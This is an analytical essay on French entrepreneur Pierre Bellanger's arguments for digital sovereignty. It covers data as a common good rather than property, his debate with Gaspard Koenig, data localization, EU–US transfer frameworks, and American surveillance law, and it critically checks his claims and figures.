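# Pierre Bellanger on personal data, data localization and European regulation of platforms

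## Who Pierre Bellanger is and why he calls data a strategic resource

Pierre Bellanger (born 14 December 1958) is a French businessman, the founder and head of the radio station Skyrock, and an early French advocate of "digital sovereignty". At the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur les « données personnelles et les activités économiques »* (2014), he defined the term for a parliamentary commission as control of our destiny on computer networks, an extension of national sovereignty. He holds that the data of a country's citizens is a strategic resource, much like a raw material, and that a country that lets others collect and process it loses jobs, tax revenue and eventually its independence. He wants France to establish national control first, then make agreements with states such as Germany or Spain.

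### Career, interests and statements

Bellanger was a biology student in Paris in the late 1970s when he joined the free radio movement, whose stations helped end the state's monopoly on broadcasting. He created Skyrock in 1985, and it became the most popular station among French teenagers and young adults. In 1993 he proposed that France Télécom, then the public telephone operator, set up an internet company called France en ligne, modelled on an American service. He explained in the sworn testimony that opens the second volume of Senator Gérard Longuet's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique* (2019) that he chose a public operator because he regards the network as a public matter. Longuet remarked that the founder of a free radio station had a lot of faith in the state. Bellanger answered that he would rather be controlled by a state in which he can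 vote.

He also has a commercial interest in the question. In 2002 Skyrock opened a blog platform, Skyblog, later Skyrock.com, which he described in 2014 as the leading French-language social network. It competed with American networks, and he promoted it as different because its users wrote under pseudonyms, could erase what they had posted and kept ownership of it. The blogs closed in August 2023, but Skyrock still sells advertising, as Google and Meta do. Bellanger told the senators in 2019 that French companies play football on a pitch that slopes towards their own goal, and that the law should level it. At an earlier Senate hearing, recorded in the Sénat's *L'Europe au secours de l'Internet*, he proposed several measures, including public support for a national rival to the American platforms, built by telephone operators and other firms. His interest does not make him wrong, but he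 often gives figures without sources, and they need checking.

He wrote on digital sovereignty in the review *Le Débat* in 2012 and again in 2015. His book *La souveraineté numérique* came out in January 2014, the month of that first Senate hearing, and the National Assembly round table followed on 18 December. In 2018 he debated Gaspard Koenig, a liberal philosopher who wants people to be able to sell their data; the Institut Diderot, a think tank, published the exchange as *Données personnelles* (Bellanger and Koenig, 2018). He testified to Longuet's inquiry on 16 May 2019 and gave a lecture the same year, "Trois empires et un garde-manger" (three empires and a larder). In March 2022 he wrote *Génération nu* (Bellanger, 2022), a satirical article in the voice of a student. The views set out here date from 2014 to 2022, all before the release of ChatGPT. They changed on one central point.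 In January 2014 he wanted individuals to own their data, but he later came to prefer a form of common ownership.

Bellanger also defines personal data much more narrowly than the law does. He means information about only the person it comes from. Article 4 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for instance through a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier. An address book is hardly personal data by Bellanger's definition, because it also describes the owner's friends, whereas under the GDPR it is personal data about the owner and each of the friends.

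France's data protection law of 1978 covered information that allowed a person to be identified, directly or indirectly, even if it also described other people. Bellanger was therefore wrong when he told the senators in 2019 that the law had used the narrow definition. His remark that personal data has almost ceased to exist is a claim about how data connects people, and it does not show that the law has nothing left to protect.

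### Data as a cure for waste

Bellanger defines data as information that reduces uncertainty. Companies and governments have to act without knowing what people will want, so in his account they either pool the risk, as insurers do, or produce too much. He says they mostly produced too much in the twentieth century. He told the senators that half of all food is lost between the farm and the plate and that 20% of water leaks from the pipes. A newspaper publisher that cannot know how many copies will sell tomorrow sends papers to every kiosk and takes back 40% of them unsold. With good data about its readers, it could print only what it will sell.

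The newspaper example works well, but the water pipe example is weak because data can only help to find a leak, and somebody still has to mend it. Still, the general idea is uncontroversial. At the 2014 round table, Benoît Tabaka cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that large-scale data analysis could save European public administrations €250 billion, mainly by catching fraud and improving services. Tabaka was then head of public policy at Google France, and Google also had an interest in the point.

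Bellanger's argument weakens when he puts a figure on the value of data. Koenig valued personal data at €1,000 billion by 2020, or 8% of European GDP, and Bellanger replied that the figure did not surprise him, because waste costs about as much. A year later he told the senators that the fight against uncertainty consumes 10 to 15% of the value of companies and administrations, and that data is worth 10 to 15% of national product. He gave no source for either number. He seems to have derived the second from the first, which is a mistake, because preventing waste can save at most what the waste costs. If a publisher spends €40 on copies that nobody buys, a perfect forecast would save it €40, and a real forecast would save less.

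Philippe Aigrain, a free-software advocate who took part in the Assemblée nationale round table, objected more broadly that nearly every business uses electricity, yet nobody concludes that the economy consists of electricity. Some very large companies do earn their money from processing data, mostly through advertising, but he denied that theirs was the dominant model of the digital economy and warned that policy built on that belief would be bad. This leaves Bellanger with the weaker claim that data can matter to almost every industry without making up a tenth of national income.

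### Why the largest holder keeps gaining

Referring to Bellanger, the French think tank Fondation Digital New Deal says that a piece of personal data has little value alone and gains value in relation to other data. For example, one person's shopping receipts are worth almost nothing, but several million people's receipts show what sells, where and to whom.

Bellanger uses Metcalfe's law to turn the observation into a prediction of monopoly. The law is a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of machines it connects, because each machine can link to every other and the number of possible links therefore rises much faster than the number of machines. Ten machines give a value of 10², or 100 units, and eleven give 11², or 121, so adding one machine makes the network 21% more valuable.

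That is how Bellanger presented the sum to the Sénat in January 2014. In 2019 he told senators that the value of *each machine* goes from 100 to 121, which is a far stronger claim. Under Metcalfe's law, the value per machine rises by only 10%, from 100/10 = 10 to 121/11 = 11. If each of the eleven machines were worth 121, the network would be worth 1,331. He also calls the growth exponential, which is wrong because the percentage gain shrinks as the network grows. The eleventh machine adds 21% to the network's value, but the hundred-and-first adds only 2%.

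The monopoly argument still holds despite the slip, because it only requires the total value of the data to follow the square law. Suppose a stock of *n* items of data is worth *n*². One more item then adds (*n* + 1)² − *n*², which is 2*n* + 1. The new item is worth 2,001 to a company with 1,000 items and 21 to a company with 10. The large company can offer about 95 times as much for the same item and still profit, and every purchase increases its advantage. Bellanger told Koenig that if people could sell their data, it would all end up with one final owner.

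But is the square law true? Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued in 2006 that it exaggerates, since most of the possible links in a large network are of little use to anyone, and they proposed *n* log *n* instead. Data used for prediction can behave differently again. The error of a simple statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The choice of rule decides who wins the auction:

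| If the value of *n* items grows as | One more item adds, for a holder of 10 | One more item adds, for a holder of 1,000 | Who bids more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 21 | 2,001 | the large holder, by about 95 times |
| *n* log *n* (natural logarithm) | 3.4 | 7.9 | the large holder, by about 2.4 times |
| √*n* | 0.15 | 0.016 | the small holder, by about 10 times |

No single row describes all data. The last row is the best guide to another million receipts of a familiar kind, which will barely improve a forecast of bread sales. Joining receipts to a second kind of record, such as journeys, may allow predictions that neither allows alone. Bellanger's best examples are of this second sort. He told the senators in 2014 that a platform which knows how people behave could undercut banks and insurers on loans and policies, because they have only part of that information. He also expected platforms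 to rent out supermarket checkout machines cheaply and earn the money back from the data. Both examples require only that a company know things its rivals do not, so they don't depend on Metcalfe's law.

Jean-Claude Seys, the president of the Institut Diderot, raised another difficulty in his preface to the debate, which is that a piece of data may gain value as more data becomes available but loses value as more organisations hold it. If every company and every party knows everything about a voter, their efforts partly cancel out. Because data can be copied, a seller can supply both the large buyer and the small one, so monopoly does not follow automatically. But if sharing the data lowers its value, the large buyer has a good reason to pay for exclusivity.

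### Cotton and cloth

Bellanger finally applies his argument to countries. He says Europeans produce a raw material, data, that foreigners extort from them and send back as high-value finished products that destroy European jobs. He compares this to cotton in Gandhi's India, and likes to say that the social networks are in California and the *plans sociaux* (mass redundancies) are in Picardy. In January 2014 he estimated that four jobs are lost for every job the internet creates, again without citing a source.

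The comparison with cotton holds only in part. Data sent to California can also stay in France, unlike cotton shipped to Manchester. The platforms also provide free services in exchange, an arrangement Koenig describes as a crude barter. He complains that the terms are unfair and that users cannot negotiate them. The comparison still holds in one respect, because the profit, skills and tax base gather where the data is processed, and on Bellanger's account that is seldom France.

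### Dependence on other people's machines

The lecture title about three empires and a larder sums up how Bellanger sees the world's powers. At Longuet's inquiry, he spoke of "cyber-empires" and discussed the United States, whose operating systems run almost everywhere; China, which has built its own closed system; and Russia, which tries to destabilise the American one. He sees Europe as a vassal. In an earlier debate with Koenig, he named only the American and Chinese empires and called Europe a free buffet.

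One senator objected that Donald Trump himself thought the big American companies did as they pleased. Bellanger replied that a state and its companies can quarrel and still share a common interest, and that they work well together without anyone directing them. He compared the relationship to that of the East India Company, a private firm with delegated public powers, and the government that sometimes called it to order. He does not think France is too small to be sovereign on the network, and he cited South Korea and Israel as countries that are.

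Bellanger sees a danger that a supplier may withdraw. In *Génération nu*, the student observes that France runs on foreign operating systems and on software whose licences the owner can revoke at any moment without compensation. He compares this to living on a rented heart-lung machine.

Two events in 2019 show how such a withdrawal can happen. In October Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, told its customers in Venezuela that it would deactivate their accounts to comply with a US presidential order. It reversed the decision within weeks, after the US government granted it a licence. In May the US government had restricted American exports to Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, and Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Unlike a Venezuelan graphic designer, Huawei had the money and engineers to develop its own operating system.

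A dispute in 2025 brought the matter to Europe. In February, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, and had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts can be true, and neither establishes who disconnected him.

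Either way, an official in the Netherlands lost the use of an American service because of an American sanction, which is the kind of event Bellanger warns about. If Microsoft is right, the court itself kept its services, so the case doesn't show a supplier cutting off a whole institution. The problem for Adobe's customers, Huawei and Khan was that they depended on software or accounts that somebody else could withdraw, not that a foreigner held too much data. The cases therefore support Bellanger's worry about dependence more than his view that data is the most important resource.

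European governments have begun to act on the same worry, sometimes at the national level, as Bellanger would want. The Dutch authorities vetoed an American group's takeover of the technology company Solvinity, and Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en nous focalisant sur notre souveraineté* (2026) presents the veto as a sign of a wider European awakening.

### Whether data is still the scarce resource

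In brief remarks on artificial intelligence, Bellanger says that learning machines depend on data, so whoever has the most data will have the strongest machines. He asked the senators in 2019 to imagine a race in which the power of each car's engine depends on the size of its fuel tank. The student in *Génération nu* goes further, saying that money hardly counts on the internet any more and that the barrier to entry is now data instead of capital.

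Yet when the same student lists what France lacks, he begins with processors. Chip manufacturing is the foundation, he says, and France seems unable to compete in it. Operating systems and software come next, and data comes last.

Figures from 2026 fit the student's list better than his slogan. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028 (Kloetzli, 2026, *Data centers en France*). Three American companies already hold two thirds of the European market for cloud services, meaning rented computing and storage, according to SKEMA Publika (2026), a business school's think tank. These figures measure control and do not directly show that computing power is scarce. European companies may well lack data too, especially the long records of searches and purchases that the platforms keep to themselves. But Europeans produce data every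 day without trying, while data centres and chips take years and a great deal of capital to build. Computing power under European control therefore looks scarcer than data, and if France kept all its data at home, it might still have to rent American machines to use it.

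## Why he wants personal data held in common rather than owned

In the 2018 debate published by Bellanger and Koenig, Bellanger said that his book of January 2014 had come close to Koenig's case for private ownership of data, and that he had since realised he was wrong. He had changed his mind long before the debate, apparently within months of the book's publication. *Le numérique et les droits fondamentaux* (2014), a study published that September by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, advised against private ownership and listed Bellanger's book in a footnote among the proposals in favour. Yet that December he told the Assemblée nationale round table that data belongs to everyone while also belonging to each person, and said he was drawing on his own contribution to the same study.

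### The ball of wool

His argument against ownership has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Personal data is information about its source alone.
2. Almost no data about people is like that, because it also reveals something about others.
3. Owning a thing includes the right to sell it.
4. Anyone who sells data about several people disposes of the other people's rights.
5. Individuals should therefore not own data.

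Bellanger thinks data is like a ball of wool, which unwinds completely when someone pulls on one end. He says we imagine it instead as a bag of marbles, from which we can take one and leave the rest. His simplest example of networked data is the address book. A person who lets an app read it hands over the details of friends who never agreed.

He also imagines a medical study in which volunteers share their supermarket receipts and researchers link a certain shopping pattern to a higher risk of colon cancer. An insurer can then charge more to a customer who shops that way, even though the customer took no part in the study. Bellanger told Longuet's inquiry in 2019 that such predictions were already possible, but he did not name a study.

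The two examples are less alike than he suggests. An address book contains facts about particular people, and the app could in principle ask each of them for permission. The volunteers' receipts supply a general rule rather than facts about the insurer's customer, and the insurer can apply that rule only if it also gets the customer's own receipts. Nobody could ask everyone affected for permission, because that would mean asking everyone who shops.

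### How much one person's data reveals about others

The first premise is Bellanger's own definition, which is narrower than the legal one. In 2018 he gave something close to the legal definition, then replaced it with the narrower one a few sentences later. But his argument holds without this premise, because it needs only the claim that most data about one person also reveals something about others.

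Genetics offers good evidence for that claim. In 2018 Yaniv Erlich and co-authors used the records of 1.28 million customers of a DNA testing company to study how an unknown person could be traced through relatives. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or someone closer. Such a match leaves around 850 candidates in the family tree. If the searcher also knows the person's sex, rough location and age to within five years, the list shrinks to 16 or 17. A database covering only 2% of a population could provide a match this close for nearly everyone in that population.

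Bellanger uses DNA as an example too, but gets it wrong. He told Koenig that anyone who reveals their genome reveals that of 99% of other human beings, since we have 99% of it in common. The part everyone shares can't identify anyone. Erlich's method depends on the small part that varies, long stretches of which people share with their relatives but not with everyone else.

Daron Acemoglu and co-authors modeled a data market in *Too Much Data* (2022). In their model, a platform buys data to predict what its users are like, and each purchase also improves its predictions about similar users. Those users then have less privacy left to protect, so they accept a lower price for their own data.

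Suppose a platform would pay up to €10 to know everything relevant about a person. Anne would want €5 for the loss of her privacy and Bob would want €20. If they had nothing in common, Anne would sell and Bob would refuse. Now suppose their characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, so that data about either one removes 0.9², or 81%, of the platform's uncertainty about the other. If Anne sells, Bob has only 19% of his privacy left to lose, so he will accept €3.80 (19% of €20). If Bob sells, Anne's price falls in the same way to €0.95. The platform pays €4.75 in total for knowledge that it values at €20, while Anne and Bob lose privacy that they valued at €25, so the trade does €5 more harm than good even though everyone agreed to it.

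Acemoglu and his co-authors found that competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and that closing the market can leave people better off. This is a serious difficulty for Koenig, because a property right gives Bob little bargaining power if Anne has already sold most of what the platform wants to know about him. But Acemoglu and his co-authors propose an intermediary rather than common ownership. It would transform the data before passing it on, to remove what it reveals about people who have not sold theirs.

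### Whether shared data rules out ownership

Bellanger's last two premises do not establish his conclusion. The law often lets people own things while restricting what they can do with them. If a field has a right of way across it, the owner can sell the field, but the buyer has to leave the path open. A French author who sells the right to publish a novel keeps the right to be named as its author. A law could likewise make people the owners of their data and forbid them to sell any data that concerns their friends. Bellanger would have to show that such a law would leave people hardly anything to own.

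His cancer example also raises a problem for his argument. The volunteers give their receipts to medical research rather than selling them, so a ban on selling data would not stop the insurer from charging its customer more. Common ownership would not stop it either if the managers of the common data allowed the study. Bellanger would presumably want them to allow it, because he expects a different approach to health data to bring a great advance in public health.

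### Koenig's case for property

Koenig sees property as a means of emancipation. Printing eventually led to authors' rights, and industry to a wider law of intellectual property. He thinks property should now extend to data, which would give individuals some power against the technology giants, as property once did against lords and aristocracies. Léger, Landreau and colleagues (2018) developed the proposal in *Mes data sont à moi* for GenerationLibre, the think tank Koenig founded. In his introduction, Koenig compares data to a common pasture that the platforms overgraze. The state could take over the pasture, regulate the shepherds, or give each of them a plot, which is the option he prefers.

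In practice, each person would have a portfolio. Someone might give health data to researchers for free, sell shopping data, and keep location data private while paying a navigation app such as Waze for its service. A lorry driver, whose journeys are worth more to Waze, could ask it for money instead. Some rights could not be sold, including the rights to have data erased and to move it to another service. Alain Grangé-Cabane, a member of the Conseil d'État, asked Koenig whether a seller would give up those rights too. Koenig replied that nobody can sell the power to consent, just as John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could sell himself into slavery. Koenig had in mind something like an author's licence, but left the details open.

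Koenig's figure of €1,000 billion would give each inhabitant of the EU about €2,000 a year from selling their data. The Conseil d'État valued one ordinary person's data at a few cents, or a few tens of cents, rising perhaps to a few euros. The gap is so large partly because the two figures measure different things. Koenig took his from the Boston Consulting Group, which counted the benefits of using data. About two thirds of those benefits went to consumers, largely as free or better services, so companies never received that money and could not pay it out. Koenig answers that a grain of wheat is worth next to nothing and yet a tonne of wheat has a price. That is true, but one person still could not make a living from their own data.

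Koenig also answers the ball of wool argument. He expects "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, to divide up the rights in shared data. Face recognition could find everyone in a group photograph, and each person could choose whether to be named and whether to ask for payment. This might work for photographs and address books, where software can identify the people concerned. It would not help the insurer's customer, who is not in the volunteers' receipts. Koenig also says he cannot see whom his location data would reveal apart from himself, but if two phones spend every night at the same address, their owners probably live together.

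His better answer is the data cooperative. He belongs to one called myCO, whose members pool their data and decide whether to sell it to companies that ask for it. Each member has one vote and an equal share of the proceeds. Koenig argues that people need to own something before they can pool it, so property would make such commons easier to create. A cooperative could also help Anne and Bob by refusing to sell unless the platform paid both properly. But it would have to recruit most of the people who resemble its members, or the platform could buy from those outside.

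Bellanger thinks a market in personal data would be unworkable. He points out that under Article 6 of the GDPR, a person consents to the use of data for specific purposes. A buyer would therefore get something more like a licence than full ownership, and would need fresh consent for a new use or a resale. Suppose one buyer sells the data to three others, each of whom sells it to three more, and so on. After four rounds of resale, 121 companies hold it (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81), and the person it came from would have had to consider each of them. If many guests at a party talk to a voice assistant such as Siri, each guest would have to consent as well.

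Koenig trusts technology to make this easy. Bellanger replies that people would then be bound by contracts they knew nothing about, carried out by computers other people had designed. He is right that individuals could not manage such a chain of contracts themselves. A cooperative might manage it for them, though its members would have to trust it to read the contracts on their behalf.

### From indivision to a common good

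Bellanger's own solution starts from the idea that society as a whole has an interest in personal data, and individuals have rights over it, such as the right to consult, correct or withdraw it. He says French law already has a name for this combination, indivision, which is the form of co-ownership that arises, for example, when three sisters inherit a house. He prefers it to the looser idea of a commons run by its users because the rules of indivision work even when some of the co-owners are crooks, while a commons, he thinks, would require more trust than people have in each other.

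He also compares data to blood, which French jurists came to regard as a part of the person outside the body. In France people can donate blood but not sell it, and he thinks it should be impossible to sell data too.

These two ideas conflict. Under Article 815 of the French Civil Code, a co-owner in an indivision can normally demand partition at any time, unless a court or an agreement has postponed it. Each sister can also sell her share to a stranger, provided she first gives the others the chance to buy it. Ordinary indivision therefore lets people take their part out and sell it, which is exactly what Bellanger wants to prevent. Its voting rules would not work for a nation either, and would be far worse than Koenig's chain of consents. Routine management requires the consent of the holders of two thirds of the shares, or some 45 million people if all 68 million inhabitants of France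 had equal shares, and a sale outside the normal running of the property requires everyone's consent.

Other parts of French law come closer. The owners of flats in a building share the staircase, and none of them can demand a piece of it separately from the flats. Article 714 of the Civil Code recognises things that belong to nobody and that everyone may use, subject to laws on that use. At the debate, Julien Aubert, a member of parliament, suggested a similar status for data, using the Latin term *res nullius*. The term was a bad choice, since a *res nullius* traditionally belongs to whoever takes it first, and Koenig uses it to describe what the platforms do now.

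Bellanger seems to know that indivision is only an analogy. In 2014 he said one could compare data to it, and in 2019 he told the senators they would have to create the new status in law. He has not said who would vote, who would manage the data or what would happen to the income.

### Why the common good should be national

By 2019 Bellanger was calling personal data a "sovereign common good" rather than just a common good. He told the senators that data forms a network linking all the citizens of a nation, and that this network is the nation's territory online. But the links in the data also cross borders. A nurse in Strasbourg may have as many contacts in Kehl, just across the Rhine, as in Lyon, and a third cousin who takes a DNA test may live on another continent. If connections made data common property, it would belong to everyone connected, which is most of humanity.

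Bellanger's better reason for choosing the nation is that a right needs a state to enforce it. He says that globalisation consists of agreements between sovereign states, like those he wants France to make about data. This argument does not depend on the ball of wool, but it also does not show that France should act before Europe, since the EU has courts, an elected parliament and a data protection law of its own. Bellanger answers that Europe makes rules without the foundations of sovereignty, like someone building a house of cards from the top. Aigrain wanted data to return physically to Europe, but he doubted that national sovereignty would bring the benefits Bellanger expected. He trusted French and European organisations no more than foreign ones.

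Bellanger also leaves unclear how much power the state would have. In 2018 he insisted that data was not a public good, because it did not belong to the state. A year later he told the senators that the first step must be the "socialisation or nationalisation" of data. He may have meant only that national law should govern it, since he immediately went on to describe creating a common good. But when Longuet asked whether the system would be compulsory, Bellanger seemed to say yes. He talked about seat belts and vaccines, and said that people have a right to harm themselves but not others. If citizens could neither leave the system nor sell their data, and a public agency decided who had access, the state would control the data whether or not it owned it.

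This worries Koenig. In the introduction to the report by Léger and colleagues, he describes a national agency that collects and encrypts the whole population's data, calls the idea "digital communism", and names Bellanger in a note. That overstates Bellanger's 2014 proposal, in which the agency would set standards and rules of access. He did not say that it would hold all the data itself. Bellanger also wants checks on the state, perhaps by communities of free-software developers. Koenig would rather rely on the law of expropriation, which is a more definite safeguard than any Bellanger has offered. The state could still take data for a tax or health database, but it would have to respect the legal limits on taking property, and people could challenge it in court.

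### The Conseil d'État's alternative

The Conseil d'État agreed with Bellanger that people should not own their data, but for different reasons. It doubted that ownership would strengthen individuals, because companies would rewrite their terms to offer a service in exchange for a licence to use the data. Collective bodies like those that collect royalties for musicians would have to divide tiny sums among millions of people who share no profession, and foreign states might not recognise the right. The Conseil did not accept the usual objection that owners would sell all their protection, since the law could make some rights impossible to sell.

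The Conseil d'État also feared that ownership would weaken regulation. French law requires companies to collect data fairly, for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary, even if the person has consented to more. If data were property, each of these rules would restrict what owners could do with it, and the state would have to justify them before the constitutional and human rights courts. The Conseil d'État expected most tax and police files to survive such a test and was more concerned about the rules that protect individuals, although Koenig told his audience in 2018 that it was worried about the tax office and the police.

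The Conseil d'État instead recommended "informational self-determination", a principle that Germany's constitutional court set out in 1983 in a case about a census. It holds that individuals should in principle be able to decide who receives their data and how it is used. The Conseil d'État wanted judges and regulators to interpret existing rights, such as access and correction, according to this principle, rather than treat it as an additional right.

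At the round table, Bellanger dismissed self-determination as an extension of the false power that users already have. He said French citizens are people in a hurry, not ninja superheroes. The criticism is fair if self-determination means clicking on "accept", but the Conseil d'État had also seen that one person's choice can affect others. It gave the example of a job applicant who shows an employer their genetic data, which may force other applicants to do the same. It concluded that the right to decide must have limits.

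French law already bars insurers that offer cover against disability or death from taking genetic test results into account, even if the customer volunteers them. A similar rule for supermarket receipts would protect the customer in Bellanger's cancer example, whoever owned the receipts.

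## Storing data at home and limiting transfers to the United States

In his debate with Koenig, published in 2018, Bellanger said that everyone now has a digital double in the United States that companies consult before offering them a plane ticket, an insurance policy or a loan. He wants to bring this double home, for reasons that go back to 2013.

That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, gave journalists thousands of its documents. They showed that under a programme called PRISM the NSA obtained emails, photographs and other content from companies including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. Another programme gathered records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The NSA and its British partner also copied traffic from the private cables between Google's data centres outside the United States.

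Bellanger told the Assemblée nationale round table in December 2014 that any firm, American or French, opens its files to its own government in a terrorism case, and that this is perfectly legitimate in a democracy. He concluded that France needs to keep its data under its own sovereignty, because without secrecy it can have no patents, diplomacy or army. He found it absurd for France to hold a magnificent parade on 14 July when it cannot keep its military correspondence secret.

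This explains why no promise from Google would satisfy him. But the tapped cables weaken the case for his remedy, since the NSA took that data without asking Google. A server in France may be harder to reach with an American court order, but American spies don't need one to break into it. Encryption is a better defence against them, and Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the round table that his company had begun encrypting traffic between its data centres for this reason.

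### Safe Harbor and its successors

EU law lets companies send personal data to a foreign country if the European Commission has certified, in an adequacy decision, that the country protects data well enough. In 2000 the Commission issued such a decision for Safe Harbor, a scheme under which American companies declared they would follow privacy principles. Tabaka cited the scheme as evidence that the legal mechanisms already existed. Bellanger called it "cosmétique juridique" (legal cosmetics), a thin film of law over a declaration of intent that nobody checked.

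Ten months later the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor, in a case that began when the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook. According to the report of a National Assembly inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), the Court's two main reasons were that American authorities had general access to the content of communications and that Europeans had no legal means of seeing, correcting or deleting the data held about them.

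Bellanger was right that the scheme was weak, but he missed the larger reason, which was that a company's promise could not bind the American government. Self-certification was a smaller problem. The judges accepted that companies could certify themselves if somebody checked them effectively, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had taken action against Google and Facebook.

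The Commission tried again in 2016 with the Privacy Shield, which added an ombudsman for complaints about surveillance. The Court struck that down too in July 2020, in its Schrems II judgment, because American surveillance was not limited to what was proportionate and the ombudsman lacked independence. It let companies keep using standard contractual clauses, whose wording the Commission approves, but required them to check whether the law of the receiving country would prevent the clauses from protecting the data.

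The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It rests on an order by President Biden that limits surveillance and lets Europeans complain to an American intelligence official, then to a new Data Protection Review Court. Schrems told the inquiry that the two sides had agreed to use the word "proportionate" without agreeing on what it means.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, holding that judicial review after collection could be enough. Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice was still pending when Chatelain reported in July 2026.

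The General Court had judged the framework as it stood in 2023. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC. The FTC enforces the companies' promises under the framework, so a president who can dismiss its members has more influence over that enforcement. Chatelain goes further, writing that the decision undermines the review court's independence and leaves the framework without a basis. This overstates the decision's effect, because the case was about the FTC, and the framework remains law until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it. Latombe also chaired the inquiry, so its report is not a neutral source on his case.

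Bellanger's 2014 assessment therefore fits two of the three schemes, and the third is in doubt. But a European court struck down those two, which is hard to reconcile with his 2019 remark to senators that Europe has very little to do with sovereignty.

### Collection, storage and control

Bellanger conflates three questions: where the data was collected, where it is stored, and whose law binds the company that holds it. In 2014 he said that European law no longer protected Europeans' data once it was on American servers. Tabaka objected that French courts already heard many cases against Google. That May, the Court of Justice had also applied European law to Google's search engine and given Europeans the right to have some results about them removed.

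Tabaka was right about the law. Bellanger also complained that most online contracts sent French users to a court in Sacramento, California. Facebook's terms named Californian courts, but in 2016 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to apply that clause against a teacher whose account Facebook had closed after he posted Courbet's painting *L'Origine du monde*.

Bellanger's place-of-collection rule would give jurisdiction over data to the courts of the place where it was collected, wherever it is stored. He would apply the same rule to taxes. Since 2018, the GDPR has come close to his rule on jurisdiction, without France having to act first. Article 3 covers companies established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 79 lets people sue in the country where they live.

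Christiane Féral-Schuhl, who co-chaired the round table, pointed out in 2014 that winning a judgment is easier than enforcing it. The head of France's data protection authority (CNIL) told Chatelain's inquiry that many firms that resell data have no office in Europe and often change their names.

The three tests can give different answers for the same data:

| French data held by | Collected in France? | Stored in France? | Foreign state that may compel the company |
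|---|---|---|---|
| An American company in Paris | Yes | Yes | United States |
| A French company in Montreal | Yes | No | Canada |
| A French company in France with a Canadian subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Possibly Canada |

The GDPR applies in all three cases. In the first, storing the data in France does not release the company from American law. The third resembles the position of OVHcloud, a French cloud company. In 2025 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud to hand over data from servers in France, Britain and Australia to Canadian police, and a French deputy raised the decision in the Assemblée nationale in *Question écrite n° 11534*. A French head office and a French server may therefore not be enough if the company also does business abroad.

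### What American law allows

Bellanger told Longuet's inquiry in 2019 that the national cloud used foreign-brand servers, that these fell under the Patriot Act and the CLOUD Act, and that nothing protected the data. He overstated the powers that these American laws grant.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government demand business records with an order from a secret court. The NSA used it to collect phone records in bulk. Congress banned this practice in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020. Chatelain attributes the NSA's access to data in American clouds to section 215, but the agency's PRISM program operated under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

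Section 702, added in 2008, matters more to Europeans. It lets the government target foreigners outside the United States to gather intelligence, and requires American providers to help. A court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve each target. The NSA could ask Microsoft for a French diplomat's emails, wherever they were stored, without a warrant naming the diplomat. It could not lawfully demand everything on Microsoft's servers.

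Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities conducting a criminal investigation can use a warrant or other legal order to obtain data that a provider under their jurisdiction possesses or controls, even if it is stored abroad. Before the act, storing data outside the United States could keep it out of reach of a warrant. In 2016, an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Storage at home was therefore a more plausible defence against American warrants when Bellanger first called for it than it is now.

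In June 2025 a Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without French agreement. He answered under oath that he could not. His admission concerned the law and did not show that Microsoft had handed over any data. Microsoft's president in France told Chatelain's inquiry in 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign authority.

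Microsoft received 5,587 requests from American authorities in the second half of 2025, of which 115 sought content stored outside the United States. Three warrants led it to disclose business customers' content stored abroad, and one of those customers was European. Chatelain points out that these three cases leave out private individuals and metadata, such as who wrote to whom. Microsoft reports the number of FISA requests only in broad bands. In the first half of 2025, FISA requests for content covered between 33,500 and 33,999 Microsoft accounts, and outsiders cannot tell how many were French.

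### From some data to all of it

In 2014 Bellanger wanted to keep "certain information" on servers in France. By 2019 he wanted all citizens' data stored there and encrypted whenever it left. He also told the senators that storing data at home would create a foundation and an industry. He mentioned that American companies in Germany used German firms to guarantee data protection. Microsoft had done this with Deutsche Telekom but had stopped taking new customers for the service the year before he spoke.

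EU law makes it hard for France alone to require that data be stored within its borders. Article 1 of the GDPR forbids member states to restrict the movement of personal data within the Union on data protection grounds. A separate regulation, which took effect twelve days after Bellanger's testimony, bans national storage requirements for non-personal data unless public security justifies them. France could probably defend such a rule for military files, but it would struggle to defend one covering every citizen's shopping records.

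Bellanger told the senators that a German company wanting to do business in France would have to seek an agreement between the French data agency and its German counterpart. That company can already move data freely between the two countries, so his proposal would restrict these transfers until the agencies reached an agreement. A requirement to store data somewhere in the EU would avoid this problem. Bellanger spoke approvingly of Thierry Breton's idea of a "Schengen of data", named after Europe's area without border checks, but he treats it as an alliance to make after France has established its own control.

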